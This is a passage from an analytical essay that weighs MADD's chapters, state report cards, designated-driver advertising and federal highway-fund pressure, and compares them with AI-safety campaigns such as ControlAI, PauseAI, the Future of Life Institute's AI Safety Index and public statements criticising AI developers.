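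The chapter counts, which range from 320 to 377, are close enough that different months or definitions could explain the gap, but the membership figures can't all measure the same thing. Phillips told D Magazine that the 600,000 members paid at least $20 a year, which would come to at least $12 million. The Los Angeles Times put MADD's total revenue at just over $12.5 million for the year to June 1984. Two million members paying $20 each would have brought in $40 million, so the two million must include many who gave only once or gave less. The same doubt applies to the 3 million members that newspapers were reporting by 1994.

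The financial figures also conflict. D Magazine describes MADD as a $2.7 million operation, which is hard to reconcile with the Los Angeles Times or with the National Academies' figure of nearly $10 million for the 1985 budget. By 1990, MADD's annual revenue had reached almost $50 million.

### Who ran the chapters, and what made them effective

*Grass-Roots Activism and the Drunk Driving Issue* (Weed, 1987) reports a telephone survey of MADD chapter officers carried out in 1984 and 1985. Most were married women with a moderate amount of education who were active in other community organisations, so MADD was recruiting people with organising experience. Many were victims or had lost relatives in crashes. The officers gave high priority to public awareness and youth education, and less to legal advocacy and helping victims. This is surprising because MADD presented itself as the voice of the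 victim. Its new executive director, Don Schaet, insisted in 1985 that it was really a victims' assistance organisation, whatever people thought about its lobbying.

Victim support seems to have taken up a lot of chapter officers' time. *Understanding Activist Leadership Effort in the Movement Opposing Drinking and Driving* (Dorius and McCarthy, 2011) examined why some leaders of local MADD and RID groups worked longer weeks than others. This mattered because John McCarthy and Mark Wolfson had concluded in 1996 that leaders' effort helped local groups gain members and money. Dorius and McCarthy's model explained 45 percent of the variation in weekly effort. A chapter's bureaucratic complexity and its work for victims predicted its leader's effort better than the leader's personal characteristics did. Greater complexity was associated with substantially longer hours for women but not for men.

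One possible explanation is that people find it harder to walk away from a bereaved family that is counting on them than to skip a letter-writing session. But the cause could run the other way, since an energetic leader will probably set up more committees and take on more families. The gender result also suggests that women did the unpaid work that all this organisation required.

None of this shows that chapters changed the law. Wolfson (1995) tested that directly in *The Legislative Impact of Social-Movement Organizations*, using logistic regression to see which features of a state's anti-drunk-driving groups predicted that it would raise the drinking age to 21 in 1985. States were more likely to do so if their groups had victims as presidents, had a larger share of victims among their members or lobbied actively. The groups' age, size and wealth made no detectable difference.

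The finding about money is uncertain. There are only 50 states, and some had already raised the drinking age, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Congress had also threatened the states' highway funds the year before, which gave every legislature a reason to act, so Wolfson was in effect studying which ones acted promptly. He suggested that resources may matter less in movements where national organisations give local groups substantial help, which is partly how a poor chapter in Ohio could manage without money of its own.

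### Lightner's removal and the dispute over MADD's purpose

In 1985 two charity watchdogs, the Better Business Bureau and the National Charities Information Bureau, criticised MADD for spending too much on administration and fundraising. According to D Magazine, the Better Business Bureau alleged that these took 70 percent of the budget and programmes took 27 percent. Direct mail is an expensive way to find donors, which may account for some of the fundraising spending.

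That summer the board refused Lightner a $10,000 bonus and removed her as chief executive and chairman. In October it replaced her as president with Phillips, who took no salary. Lightner became a consultant at $7,000 a month, a slightly higher rate than her reported salary of $76,000 a year. One MADD official said the board had decided that the organisation was too big for one person to manage and that Lightner would not accept a limited role. Lightner said she felt punished for MADD's success.

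Some of Lightner's supporters were angry. Marinelle Timmons, the Texas state director, complained that the board had turned an effective grassroots group into a "structured corporation" and predicted that MADD would fade away. Timmons said chapters around the country were waiting to see what the new leaders would do, but wanted nine of the 17 seats on the national board and a procedure for recalling directors. The new leaders tried to keep the chapters' support by abolishing the $200 fee for starting a chapter and the rule that chapters send headquarters 8 percent of the money they raised.

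MADD survived and settled on an arrangement in which victims take turns as president and public face, while a professional chief executive and permanent staff run the national organisation. Volunteers still did most of the work, and *Clinical Action against Drunk Driving* puts the number of employees at fewer than 500. So professionals took over MADD's management more than they replaced its local activists, and the rotating presidency preserved the victim leadership that Wolfson found important.

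The argument over MADD's purpose lasted much longer. By 1994 Lightner was working for a consultancy that represented restaurants serving alcohol, and preparing to lobby against lowering the blood alcohol limit from 0.10 to 0.08. She wanted states to concentrate on repeat offenders, like the man who killed her daughter. In 2002 she said MADD had become "far more neo-prohibitionist" than she had ever wanted, and that she had founded it to deal with drunk driving, not alcohol.

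MADD's president, Rebecca Brown, had answered the earlier criticism in the Los Angeles Times' *The Company She Keeps* (1994). Brown said she was grateful to Lightner and that the disagreement was only about the limit. She said MADD had "a great deal of research" showing that even experienced drivers were impaired at 0.08. She also said MADD believed that nobody should drive after drinking at all, which is a strict position but still one about driving.

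Lightner had a better case on MADD's later work. MADD added preventing underage drinking to its mission in the late 1990s and later supported higher alcohol taxes, which people who never drive drunk also pay. The National Academies judged that the broader mission had been less successful than the earlier one. Yet Lightner counted the drinking age of 21, itself a limit on drinking, among her own achievements, so any drift towards controlling alcohol began under her.

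### AI groups and their members

AI campaigners have organised in several different ways, and none closely matches MADD. ControlAI, which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, relies on paid staff who brief politicians. In 2026, lgonza and a co-author compared it with eight other British campaigns. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on their draft, so their verdict that it is unusually efficient deserves somewhat less weight, but the counts are still informative. ControlAI had about three people working on the British parliament and devolved legislatures, and went from no contacts in December 2024 to 125 signatories in May 2026. The statement they signed says superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

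About half of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it went on to sign. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, but ControlAI estimates that the more than 10,000 emails sent by British subscribers produced only five to ten signatures. This supports Wolfson's doubts about the value of size. But a signature commits a politician to very little. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it when the comparison came out. The comparison also includes Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a climate campaign with some 200,000 letter-writers, which got its law passed in three and a half years. Briefings can start a coalition, but politicians facing a hard vote may also want to hear from their constituents.

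PauseAI, which seeks an international treaty to halt the most advanced AI development, comes closer to the chapter model. It has national groups in countries including Australia, Germany and Spain, and relies heavily on volunteers. One Australian volunteer spent about six hours on a first email to a politician, then left the first meeting demoralised after a staff member said no constituent had ever raised AI. The Australian group now gives newcomers sample emails and can send an experienced volunteer with them to a meeting. MADD's training also meant that new activists didn't have to learn everything alone. One PauseAI organiser put ControlAI's budget at about ten times PauseAI's. PauseAI has no branch in China. PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leadership, sends volunteers to congressional offices in their home districts.

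A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances against AI. This makes it hard to keep the group to one purpose, a problem Lightner would recognise from MADD.

Mothers Against Media Addiction (MAMA) borrows most openly from MADD. Julie Scelfo, a former *New York Times* journalist, founded it to help parents press for changes in schools and in local and state policy. It campaigns on smartphones and social media, so AI concerns it mainly where it overlaps with them. The Information's *Mad Moms Stigmatized Drunk Driving* reports that when Andrew Gounardes, a New York state senator, needed support for two social-media bills, he knew to call MAMA. An organised group of parents can help a sympathetic legislator by filling a hearing room at short notice.

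The parents suing chatbot companies have the legitimacy that Wolfson identified, and some of them already testify and campaign. Their main organised help has come from lawyers, such as those at Tech Justice Law. A network that supported newly bereaved families, as MADD's chapters did, might turn more of them into lasting campaigners. Such a network would have trouble copying MADD's court monitoring, because every county had drunk drivers to prosecute, while chatbot cases are few and a settlement can end one before there is anything to watch in court. Catastrophic AI risk has no victims to support and no cases to attend, so a local group focused on it has to find other regular work, which at present mostly means contacting politicians.

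### Report cards for governors

In 1991 MADD found a way to give all its chapters something to campaign on at the same time. It began to publish "Rating the States", an assessment of what each state was doing about drunk driving. The first report, *Rating the States* (1991), drew on a questionnaire of 63 questions that 49 of the 50 states returned. MADD revised the method for 1993, when it worked like this:

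1. MADD and another safety group, Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, assembled a panel of experts from universities, research organisations and government. The panel decided how much each section and question would count before it saw any answers.
2. MADD sent the questionnaire to the official in charge of highway safety in each state, with federal figures on deaths and arrests already filled in for checking. A local MADD leader reviewed the state's replies.
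3. The panel scored 11 areas, including enforcement, legislation and the treatment of victims. States that could not complete the survey received slightly less than the average mark for what was missing, because the gaps tended to fall where a state was weak.
4. The panel combined the scores into an overall grade, with extra weight for areas such as progress in reducing deaths.
5. MADD announced the grades in Washington just before Thanksgiving, and many chapters held their own news conferences about their state's result, often with state officials present.

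MADD graded the states, which its federal allies could not easily do because ranking states they worked with would have been politically awkward. The grades also caused difficulty for MADD's own chapters. Some leaders in states with high grades worried that the praise would reduce the pressure for change, and some in states with low grades feared damage to their relations with officials.

Brown and Russell credit the grades with getting action on bills that had repeatedly stalled, and with prompting several governors to set up or revive task forces on drunk driving. But Brown had led the rating programme, and the two don't name the bills. Nobody has compared what the states did with what they would have done without the grades. The nation's grade fell from B− in 1993 to C+ in 1999 and C in 2002, according to The Auto Channel's *USA's Drunk Driving Report Card Drops to 'C' Grade* (2002), so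 the grades did not produce steady improvement even by MADD's standards.

Independent evidence suggests that the grades tracked drunk driving. The CDC's *Stronger State DUI Prevention Activities May Reduce Alcohol-Impaired Driving* summarises a study in which the federal public-health agency compared MADD's grades with a 1997 national telephone survey. People in states with a D were 60 percent more likely to report driving after drinking too much than people in states with an A. But states where drunk driving is less accepted may also find it easier to pass strict laws, so the study doesn't establish that the laws caused the difference, let alone that the grades did.

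MADD has since made its demands simpler. In 2019 it rated states on a five-star scale and attributed that year's rise in the national average to Kentucky and New Jersey, which had passed laws requiring ignition interlocks for all offenders. An ignition interlock is a breath tester that stops a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) grades states only on their interlock laws, and the average state fails. A governor can tell which bill to sign more easily from a failing grade on interlocks than from poor marks in 11 areas.

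### Report cards for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades AI companies in a similar way in its *AI Safety Index*. A panel of outside experts grades each company using public information and a questionnaire. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and none of the seven companies scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

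A company can respond to a grade like this by publishing a safety policy, answering the questionnaire or letting outsiders test its models. These steps are fairly easy, and refusing is embarrassing when a competitor has a higher grade. A bad grade is unlikely to make a company delay a powerful model until someone can demonstrate that it is controllable, because the company could lose its place in the market. Governors had more reason to act on a bad grade, since a stricter drunk-driving law didn't put a state at much of a disadvantage against its neighbours, and voters who heard about the grade could remove the governor. Few people choose a chatbot by its maker's safety grade, so the index probably has more influence through employees, investors and legislators than through customers.

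Companies may also learn to improve their grades without improving safety. When a volunteer proposed ethical-investment guidelines for AI at a meeting of PauseAI's national groups, a representative who had worked on climate change raised this danger and gave examples of corporate greenwashing. MADD was partly protected from this problem because it could count deaths. In 1996, trends in alcohol-related deaths made up 30 percent of a state's grade, according to the Minnesota Daily, so a governor could not get full marks through paperwork alone. FLI could do something similar for present AI harms if companies had to report injuries in a consistent way. A catastrophe that hasn't happened has no deaths to count, so graders have to judge companies by their precautions.

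## Changing what people considered acceptable

A report card could embarrass a governor, but it had little effect on someone leaving a bar. The police caught very few drunk drivers, so usually the only people who could object were the driver's companions, many of whom had been drinking too. Campaigners therefore tried to change the *social norm*, the shared expectation about what people do and approve of. People uphold such norms by praising and blaming one another.

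### How a norm changes

People first have to learn that others disapprove of drunk driving. A passenger who privately thinks the driver is too drunk may keep quiet because everyone else in the car is quiet. In 1948, the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton argued that people apply inconvenient norms leniently, to themselves and to others, until heavy publicity about a violation forces them to take a side in public (cited in Yanovitzky, 2000, *Mass Media, Social Control, and Health Behavior Change*).

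Even when people disapprove of drunk driving, a drinker who came by car still needs a way home, so there has to be an easy alternative. Friends can then enforce the rule, because they can suggest another way home when they tell someone not to drive.

Research on student drinking suggests that changing beliefs is not enough to change behaviour. *Process and outcome evaluation of a social norms approach intervention* describes a social-media campaign that the University of Antwerp and the city of Antwerp aimed at students in 2022 and 2023. The campaign corrected some of the students' mistaken ideas about how much their peers drank, but they did not significantly change their own drinking compared with students in Ghent, who had no campaign. Elder, Shults and colleagues (2005), who reviewed school programmes against drunk driving, found too little evidence to judge whether social norms campaigns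 worked.

### "Friends Don't Let Friends Drive Drunk"

In 1983 NHTSA and the Ad Council, a non-profit that produces public service advertising, began a joint campaign against drunk driving. AEF's *Drunk Driving Prevention (1983-Present)*, a history from an advertising-industry foundation, gives the original slogan as "Drinking & Driving Can Kill A Friendship". The first advertisement showed two glasses crashing into each other. It targeted people aged 16 to 24, who accounted for 42 percent of fatal alcohol-related crashes. By April 1986, 62 percent of young Americans told the pollster Roper that they had become more conscious of the danger, and 34 percent said they refused to drink at all when they planned to drive.

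AEF dates the better-known slogan, "Friends Don't Let Friends Drive Drunk", to 1990. The Ad Council's *Buzzed Driving Prevention* dates it to 1983, but AEF is probably right, since it records a different slogan for 1983. The wording matters because the first slogan warned the drinker, while the second gave the friend a duty to step in. The friend was likely to be thinking more clearly and had less to lose by speaking up. The new slogan also gave the friend an excuse to take the drinker's keys, since doing so could now be seen as loyalty.

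It made sense for the advertising to appeal to friends and relatives. According to *Latest Approaches to Preventing Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, they often succeed when they ask a drunk person not to drive, particularly if they are wives or girlfriends. Older and more sober people generally do better. But nobody had tested a programme designed to make such requests more common. AEF reports that at one point more than 68 percent of Americans exposed to the advertising had acted to stop someone from driving drunk. It gives no figure for people who had not seen the advertisements, and people who remember them may be more likely to have stepped in anyway.

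The slogan also left drinkers to decide whether they were drunk. In 2005, with deaths rising again, the Ad Council replaced it with "Buzzed Driving is Drunk Driving".

### Designated drivers on prime-time television

The *designated driver*, the member of a group who stays sober and drives the others home, offered an easy alternative to drunk driving. The idea came from Scandinavia, and in late 1988 the Harvard School of Public Health started a campaign to popularise it. Jay Winsten, an assistant dean, ran the campaign as the Harvard Alcohol Project. The Harvard Crimson's article on the launch, *SPH Joins TV Alcohol Program*, reports that Winsten had enlisted 13 Hollywood studios, which together made 70 percent of prime-time entertainment on network television.

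Winsten wanted writers to add a line or two of dialogue without changing the plot. A character arriving at a party might turn down a drink with "No thanks, I'm driving", or a couple might discuss which of them would drive that night. *Harvard Alcohol Project*, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's own account, says that staff spent 25 working weeks in Hollywood and met 250 people individually. Grant Tinker, a former chairman of NBC, helped them get meetings. Over four years, writers worked the subject into more than 160 prime-time programmes, including episodes of *Cheers*, *Dallas* and *L.A. Law*. The three main networks also broadcast their own announcements, and the industry valued the donated airtime at more than $100 million a year.

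The theory was that viewers learn what is normal by watching characters they like. When a popular character asks for a soft drink and friends think nothing of it, viewers see that staying sober is unremarkable, rather than just being told they ought to do it. The slogan, "The Designated Driver is the Life of the Party", also flattered the driver. The campaign asked little of people, since only one person in each group had to abstain and the job could rotate. Everyone else could go on drinking, which is partly why brewers and distillers endorsed the idea, according to HuffPost's *The Designated Driver Campaign*. Before the launch, 78 percent of adults had told Gallup they would be willing to take a turn.

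William DeJong, the centre's research director, told The Harvard Crimson that it would monitor the results but would not conduct "a full-blown investigation". Most of the evidence on the campaign therefore comes from surveys that other organisations ran for their own purposes.

### How many people used designated drivers, and how sober the drivers were

The use of designated drivers spread widely. By 1991, 37 percent of Americans and 52 percent of those under 30 had served as one, according to Roper polls cited by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. NHTSA now reports that 72 percent of drivers have done so.

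These polls depend on people's memory of a praiseworthy act. The National Roadside Survey is better evidence because it tested drivers' breath for alcohol. Researchers stopped drivers at randomly chosen places on weekend nights, and in 1996 about 95 percent agreed to a test and an interview.

| Year | Drivers who had been drinking | Drivers who called themselves designated |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 25.9% | 5% |
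| 1996 | 16.9% | 24.7% |
| 2007 | 12% | 30% |

A fivefold rise between 1986 and 1996 is hard to explain without the campaign, which had made the phrase familiar enough to enter a dictionary in 1991. The fall in drinking among drivers is harder to attribute to the campaign, because the first two surveys were ten years apart and states passed many laws in that time.

The survey also showed a weakness, since about a third of the designated drivers in 1996 had some alcohol in their blood. The figure for all drivers was 16.9 percent, which implies about 12 percent for the other drivers. This comparison is unfair to the designated drivers, because the others included people who had spent the evening at work or at the cinema. Among drivers coming from bars, the designated ones were no more likely than the rest to have been drinking. Of the designated drivers, 82 percent had a BAC of 0.02 or less,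 and 95 percent were below 0.08.

*Breath alcohol concentrations of designated drivers* (2013) reported worse results from a college bar district in the south-eastern United States. Researchers tested bar patrons on six occasions over three months and found 165 who said they were designated drivers. About 40 percent of them had been drinking, and 18 percent had a level of 0.05 or more, enough to impair driving. The impaired ones tended to be habitually heavier drinkers. One district full of students can't represent the country, but designated drivers are most needed in places like it.

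Part of the trouble was that people meant different things by "designated driver." CDC's *Effectiveness of Designated Driver Promotion Programs to Reduce Alcohol-Impaired Driving is Unknown* gives the strict definition, under which the group picks the driver before anyone starts drinking and the driver has no alcohol. A looser definition requires only that the driver stay under the legal limit. In practice, some groups waited until the end of the evening and picked whoever seemed least drunk.

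The CDC page summarises a 2005 review by Ditter and colleagues, who looked for evidence that promoting designated drivers reduces drunk driving. They found only one adequate study of a mass campaign, from Australia. The share of people who said they "always" chose a designated driver rose by 13 percentage points, but the share who reported driving while impaired or riding with an impaired driver did not change significantly. The other studies covered bars that offered free soft drinks or food to designated drivers. In seven of these studies, the typical gain was 0.9 designated drivers per bar per night. Ditter and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to recommend either approach.

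Designated drivers can become more common without drunk driving falling. The people who took up the practice may have been cautious already, and would otherwise have called a taxi or drunk less. Groups may also have used a designated driver for planned evenings while still driving home drunk from unplanned ones. NHTSA also mentions the concern that passengers with a safe ride home will drink more. In the 2007 roadside survey, more than a third of designated drivers' passengers had been drinking, compared with a fifth of other passengers. But people arrange a designated driver when they expect to drink, so the difference doesn't show that having one made them drink more.

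### Why the fall in deaths doesn't settle the matter

Alcohol-related traffic deaths had stopped falling in the mid-1980s, but between 1988 and 1992 they dropped by 25 percent, from 23,641 to 17,699. Other traffic deaths fell by 5 percent. These figures come from a 2017 Harvard Business School case study by Howard Koh and Pamela Yatsko, which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reprints in part. Koh was a professor at the school that had run the campaign.

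Safer cars and better roads can't explain why alcohol-related deaths fell five times as fast as other traffic deaths, because they protect sober people as well. But this comparison doesn't separate the campaign's effect from that of other measures aimed at drinkers. *Preventing Impaired Driving* (Hingson, Heeren and Winter, 1999) reports that every state had raised its drinking age to 21 by 1988, the year the campaign began. It also cites research linking administrative licence revocation to a fall of up to 9 percent in alcohol-related fatal crashes. The country was also in recession for part of the period, and people with less money go out less.

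Two rival campaigns have been credited with the same fall in deaths. Koh and Yatsko point to the steep decline from 1990 to 1992, which coincided with the height of the Harvard project. AEF says that the "Friends" advertisements of 1990 were "instrumental" in a 10 percent fall between 1990 and 1991. Both claims rely on timing, which fits the two campaigns equally well.

Surveys of behaviour don't closely match the trend in deaths either. Balmforth (1998) reports that 28 percent of people aged 16 to 64 had driven within two hours of drinking during the past year, both in 1991 and in 1993. The share fell to 24 percent in 1995, after deaths had levelled off. This measure includes people who drove after one beer, so it could hide a change among heavier drinkers. But Koh and Yatsko say most of the progress was among social drinkers, and the survey should have picked up a change in their habits.

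The campaign's effects can't be judged definitively because the programmes aired nationwide, which left no part of the country to serve as a control group. The campaign very probably made designated driving an ordinary practice, but the evidence that it saved lives is much weaker.

### Three routes from the news to the road

Itzhak Yanovitzky tried to separate influences that had all been at work at once. His study, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Pennsylvania, covers 1978 to 1995 and follows three routes by which news coverage might have reduced drunk driving:

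- **Direct:** people read about the danger, or about police crackdowns, and change their own behaviour.
- **Through policy:** coverage prompts politicians to pass and enforce laws, and the laws change behaviour.
- **Through norms:** coverage makes drunk driving less acceptable, and disapproval from other people changes behaviour.

Yanovitzky counted 15,914 national news stories about drunk driving. His measure of behaviour was the estimated share of drivers with a BAC of 0.10 or more, taken from the federal census of fatal crashes. His four measures of policy were federal money for enforcement, federal money for prevention, the spread of state laws on administrative licence revocation, and the spread of state laws on per se limits.

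Norms were the hardest to measure. No survey had asked the same people about drunk driving throughout the period, so he used the share of high-school seniors who disapproved of weekend binge drinking. Seniors had also answered a question about drunk driving since 1984, and the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.91. Still, teenagers' views on binge drinking are an indirect measure of what adults thought of drunk drivers.

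The basic statistical model was simple:

*drunk driving now = a + b × drunk driving in the previous period + c × news coverage in the previous period*

The second term accounts for the existing trend. If *c* is negative and statistically significant, drunk driving fell more after periods of heavy coverage than its past would predict. To test whether news coverage reduced drunk driving by changing policy, Yanovitzky added one policy measure at a time and checked whether the effect of news remained.

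In an analysis that used monthly data and did not include a measure of policy, more coverage predicted less drunk driving among drivers aged 18 to 20 and those aged 21 to 34, but made no difference among drivers over 35. Stories about new laws and enforcement had no significant effect in any age group, which counts against the idea that news of crackdowns scared people out of driving drunk. Yanovitzky interprets the results as a 0.6 to 0.8 percent fall in drunk driving for each additional story. That can't be right with an average of about 74 stories a month, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

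Once he included policy, the direct effect of news shrank to almost nothing and lost statistical significance, whichever of the four policy measures he used. This test used 17 yearly observations instead of 215 monthly ones, but the smaller sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the effect of news on younger drivers remained significant in yearly data when he included disapproval instead of policy. However, news and legislation rose together in the early 1980s, and 17 observations are few for separating their effects.

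The age groups differed in a way that matters for anyone hoping to copy the norm campaigns.

| Age of drivers | Drunk driving, 1978–1995 | Laws and enforcement | Disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | Fell by about half | Three of four measures predicted a fall | No significant effect |
| 21–34 | Fell by about two-thirds | All four measures predicted a fall | No significant effect |
| Over 35 | Low, with little change | No significant effect | Predicted a fall |

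Disapproval predicted behaviour only among older drivers, whose behaviour hardly changed. Among younger drivers, who account for most of the improvement, the measurable effects came from laws and enforcement. Yanovitzky had expected this. He argued that older drivers generally conform to what society expects, while young drivers can ignore adults' disapproval as long as their friends don't share it.

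He also tested whether news had changed the norm in the first place. One model assumed that opinions spread only through conversation, so that people who disapprove win over some of those who don't, and the reverse. Another let news stories win people over as well:

*P(t) = P(t−1) + [k₁P(t−1) + k₃N(t)] × [1 − P(t−1)] − k₂[1 − P(t−1)] × P(t−1)*

Here *P* is the share of students who disapprove and *N* is recent coverage, with each story's weight halving every day. The constants *k₁* and *k₂* measure how persuasive each side is in conversation, and *k₃* measures how persuasive the news is. A model with conversation alone explained 84 percent of the variation in disapproval, barely more than a straight upward line, which explained 83 percent. Adding the news raised this to 88 percent. Disapproval had been rising slowly all along, and the burst of coverage in the early 1980s hardly changed the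 trend.

Norms could still matter despite these results. After allowing for the existing trend, Yanovitzky found that disapproval was much more closely tied to new laws than to news coverage. People can learn from a law what their neighbours will no longer tolerate, and legislators are more willing to pass one when voters already disapprove of the behaviour. Patrick O'Malley and Lloyd Johnston, who ran the student survey, gave norms more credit than Yanovitzky did. Koh and Yatsko report that O'Malley and Johnston thought changing acceptability among young people might largely explain the decline in drunk driving among high-school seniors from 1984 to 1997. They listed MADD, the higher drinking age and the designated-driver campaign as likely causes of that change. The higher drinking age was a law, so even on their account the norm did not change through persuasion alone.

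### What advertising achieved elsewhere

The effect of a campaign is easier to test when it ran in one town and not in another than when it ran on national television. *Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns for Reducing Drinking and Driving* (Elder, Shults and colleagues, 2004) reviewed eight studies from the United States, Australia and New Zealand. It included only studies in which other measures stayed roughly constant or the analysis adjusted for changes in them. The median fall in crashes was 13 percent, and the middle half of the results lay between 6 and 14 percent.

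The most persuasive result came from Kansas. Wichita ran paid advertisements that showed young men fairly mild consequences of drinking and driving, and how to avoid them. Kansas City ran the same advertisements as free public service announcements, which reached about half as much of the audience and had an estimated effect about half as large. A coincidental trend would be unlikely to match the amount of advertising so closely.

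Other studies were much weaker. In the Australian state of Victoria, advertisements showed graphic crash scenes and ended with the line "Drink and drive—You're a bloody idiot!" Critics questioned whether the evaluation had properly separated the effect of the advertisements from the effects of increased roadside breath testing and an economic downturn. A study in Vermont had such small samples that it estimated an absurd fall of 158 percent in drunk drivers relative to the comparison counties.

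Elder and colleagues attached conditions to their conclusion. Most of the successful campaigns had paid for airtime, reached a large audience and run where police were already enforcing the law strictly. Several had tested their messages beforehand. The review mentions an earlier campaign for moderate drinking that skipped this step, and over a third of people surveyed thought its advertisements were promoting alcohol. Advertisements that warned of arrest did no better or worse than those about injury and shame. CDC's *Mass Media Campaigns are Effective in Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving* reports that for the two campaigns with cost figures, the estimated benefits were 8 and 21 times the cost.

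A later review by Yadav and Kobayashi (2015), titled *Effectiveness of mass media campaigns for reducing alcohol-impaired driving and alcohol-related crashes*, was less encouraging. It covered 19 studies, three of them from the earlier review. The seven that could be pooled gave a relative risk of 1.00, meaning no effect, with a margin of about 6 percent either way. That average isn't decisive because the studies' methods differed so much, and those that isolated the effect of advertising still showed a median fall of about 15 percent. Good advertising on top of strict enforcement probably reduces crashes somewhat, but a campaigner shouldn't count on the earlier review's 13 percent. Neither review evaluated lines of dialogue in television drama.

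### Whose behaviour an AI norm would govern

The designated-driver campaign asked millions of people to do something small. Each person who did it made the roads a little safer whatever the others did, so the campaign could save lives even if most drinkers ignored it. Parents deciding whether to let a 13-year-old use a companion chatbot are in a similar position. Any of them can refuse, and refusing gets easier when the parents of the child's friends do too. They would also need an easy alternative, such as a homework assistant that won't play a romantic partner. Parents could adopt this norm without anyone's permission, and it could reduce the harm AI does now.

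Catastrophic AI risk comes from building and deploying the most powerful models, which only a few companies can do. A customer who gives up a chatbot doesn't stop its maker from training the next one. Because there are so few developers, campaigners can name every company and watch what it does. But a norm of restraint would work only if nearly all of them followed it. If four out of five held back, the fifth could still build the dangerous system and would take the others' customers. Each company can therefore argue that its own restraint would achieve nothing. A drunk driver can't argue this, because the roads are safer with even one fewer drunk driver.

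Disapproval of AI developers is also harder to establish. Hardly anyone defended drunk driving in public. Yanovitzky thought this one-sided debate made drunk driving unusual, and he expected less change on issues where people openly disagreed, such as smoking and guns. AI developers have many defenders, who can point to useful products and to the danger of leaving the technology to a less careful rival.

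### Attempts to shame AI developers

The Future of Life Institute tried to make one kind of AI development unacceptable with its *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025). The statement called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The signatories ranged from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Such a politically varied list shows people who were privately worried that others share their concern, which is what the first stage of a campaign to change norms requires.

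The later stages are missing. The statement welcomes useful AI tools as the alternative to superintelligence, but companies build many of those tools on the same general models that they are trying to make more powerful. Developers also have no equivalent of a breath test to check whether a model has crossed the line between the two. There is no evidence that the statement slowed anyone down. Thirteen months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026).

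On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, organised a statement that targeted a single company, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also object that in February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*.

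Anthropic has presented itself as unusually careful, so this accusation could hurt it more than it would hurt a company without that reputation, especially among recruits and investors. But the statement condemns a company, whereas the drunk-driving movement condemned an act. The signers include both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, and these groups are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do differently. A rival might also conclude that promising nothing is safer, since the critics singled out a company that had made promises and withdrawn them. By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that the statement had changed Anthropic's conduct, though less than three weeks had passed.

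Employees are better placed than outsiders to enforce a norm. Young drivers could ignore strangers' disapproval more easily than their friends', and a developer's employees are its closest equivalent to those friends. Employees see the models before release, and the company can't easily replace its whole staff. Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop. However, "many" is imprecise, and alarmed employees have more reason than their colleagues to talk to a reporter.

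The companies' replies come closest to showing an effect. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. But neither reply shows that a company has delayed a model because its staff objected. Even a delay might change less than it seems to, since staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

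## Federal highway money as a lever on the states

Yanovitzky's figures suggest that young drivers responded to laws and enforcement more than to disapproval. Congress wanted stricter laws in every state but could not easily write them itself. States license drivers, define traffic offences and run most of the courts that try them. The Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition in 1933, also left them in control of alcohol. But Congress paid for a large share of their main roads, and from 1982 it used that money to influence state legislatures.

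### The drinking age

In the early 1970s, after the voting age fell to 18, more than half the states lowered their drinking ages. Many later raised them again, though not all to the same age. New Jersey set its age at 21 in 1983 while New York's was 19, so a 19-year-old from New Jersey could drive to New York, drink legally in a bar and drive home. A state that raised its age alone therefore gave some young people a reason to combine drinking with a long drive, and the neighbouring state had little reason to raise its own.

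Congress began with *incentive grants*, extra federal money for states that pass specified laws. The Alcohol Traffic Safety and National Driver Register Act of October 1982 authorised $125 million over three years. To earn a basic grant, a state had to make driving with a BAC of 0.10 an offence in itself, suspend a first offender's licence for at least 90 days, and give repeat offenders at least 48 hours in jail or ten days of community service. It also had to step up enforcement and publicity. A drinking age of 21 counted towards a supplementary grant, but states could earn that grant through other measures. In the summer of 1984, fewer than half the states had a drinking age of 21.

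Congress then turned to *withholding*, under which a state loses part of its existing federal money if it doesn't pass a specified law. Reagan at first opposed this as an intrusion on the states, but he came to support it in June 1984 and signed the National Minimum Drinking Age Act the next month. A state could still choose its own drinking age. But if it let people under 21 buy alcohol or possess it in public, the federal government would withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds in fiscal year 1987, which began in October 1986, and 10 percent in fiscal year 1988. The original penalty ended after those two years, so a state could have waited it out. In 1986, Congress made the 10 percent penalty permanent to prevent this.

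Wyoming became the last state to comply in the middle of 1988. Some states complied grudgingly. Louisiana made it illegal for people under 21 to buy alcohol, but until the mid-1990s it let shops and bars sell to anyone over 18. The federal law covered only purchase and public possession, so Louisiana kept its highway money.

Some states had been raising their drinking ages before Congress threatened their highway money, and some of the rest would have followed anyway, but they probably would not all have done so within four years.

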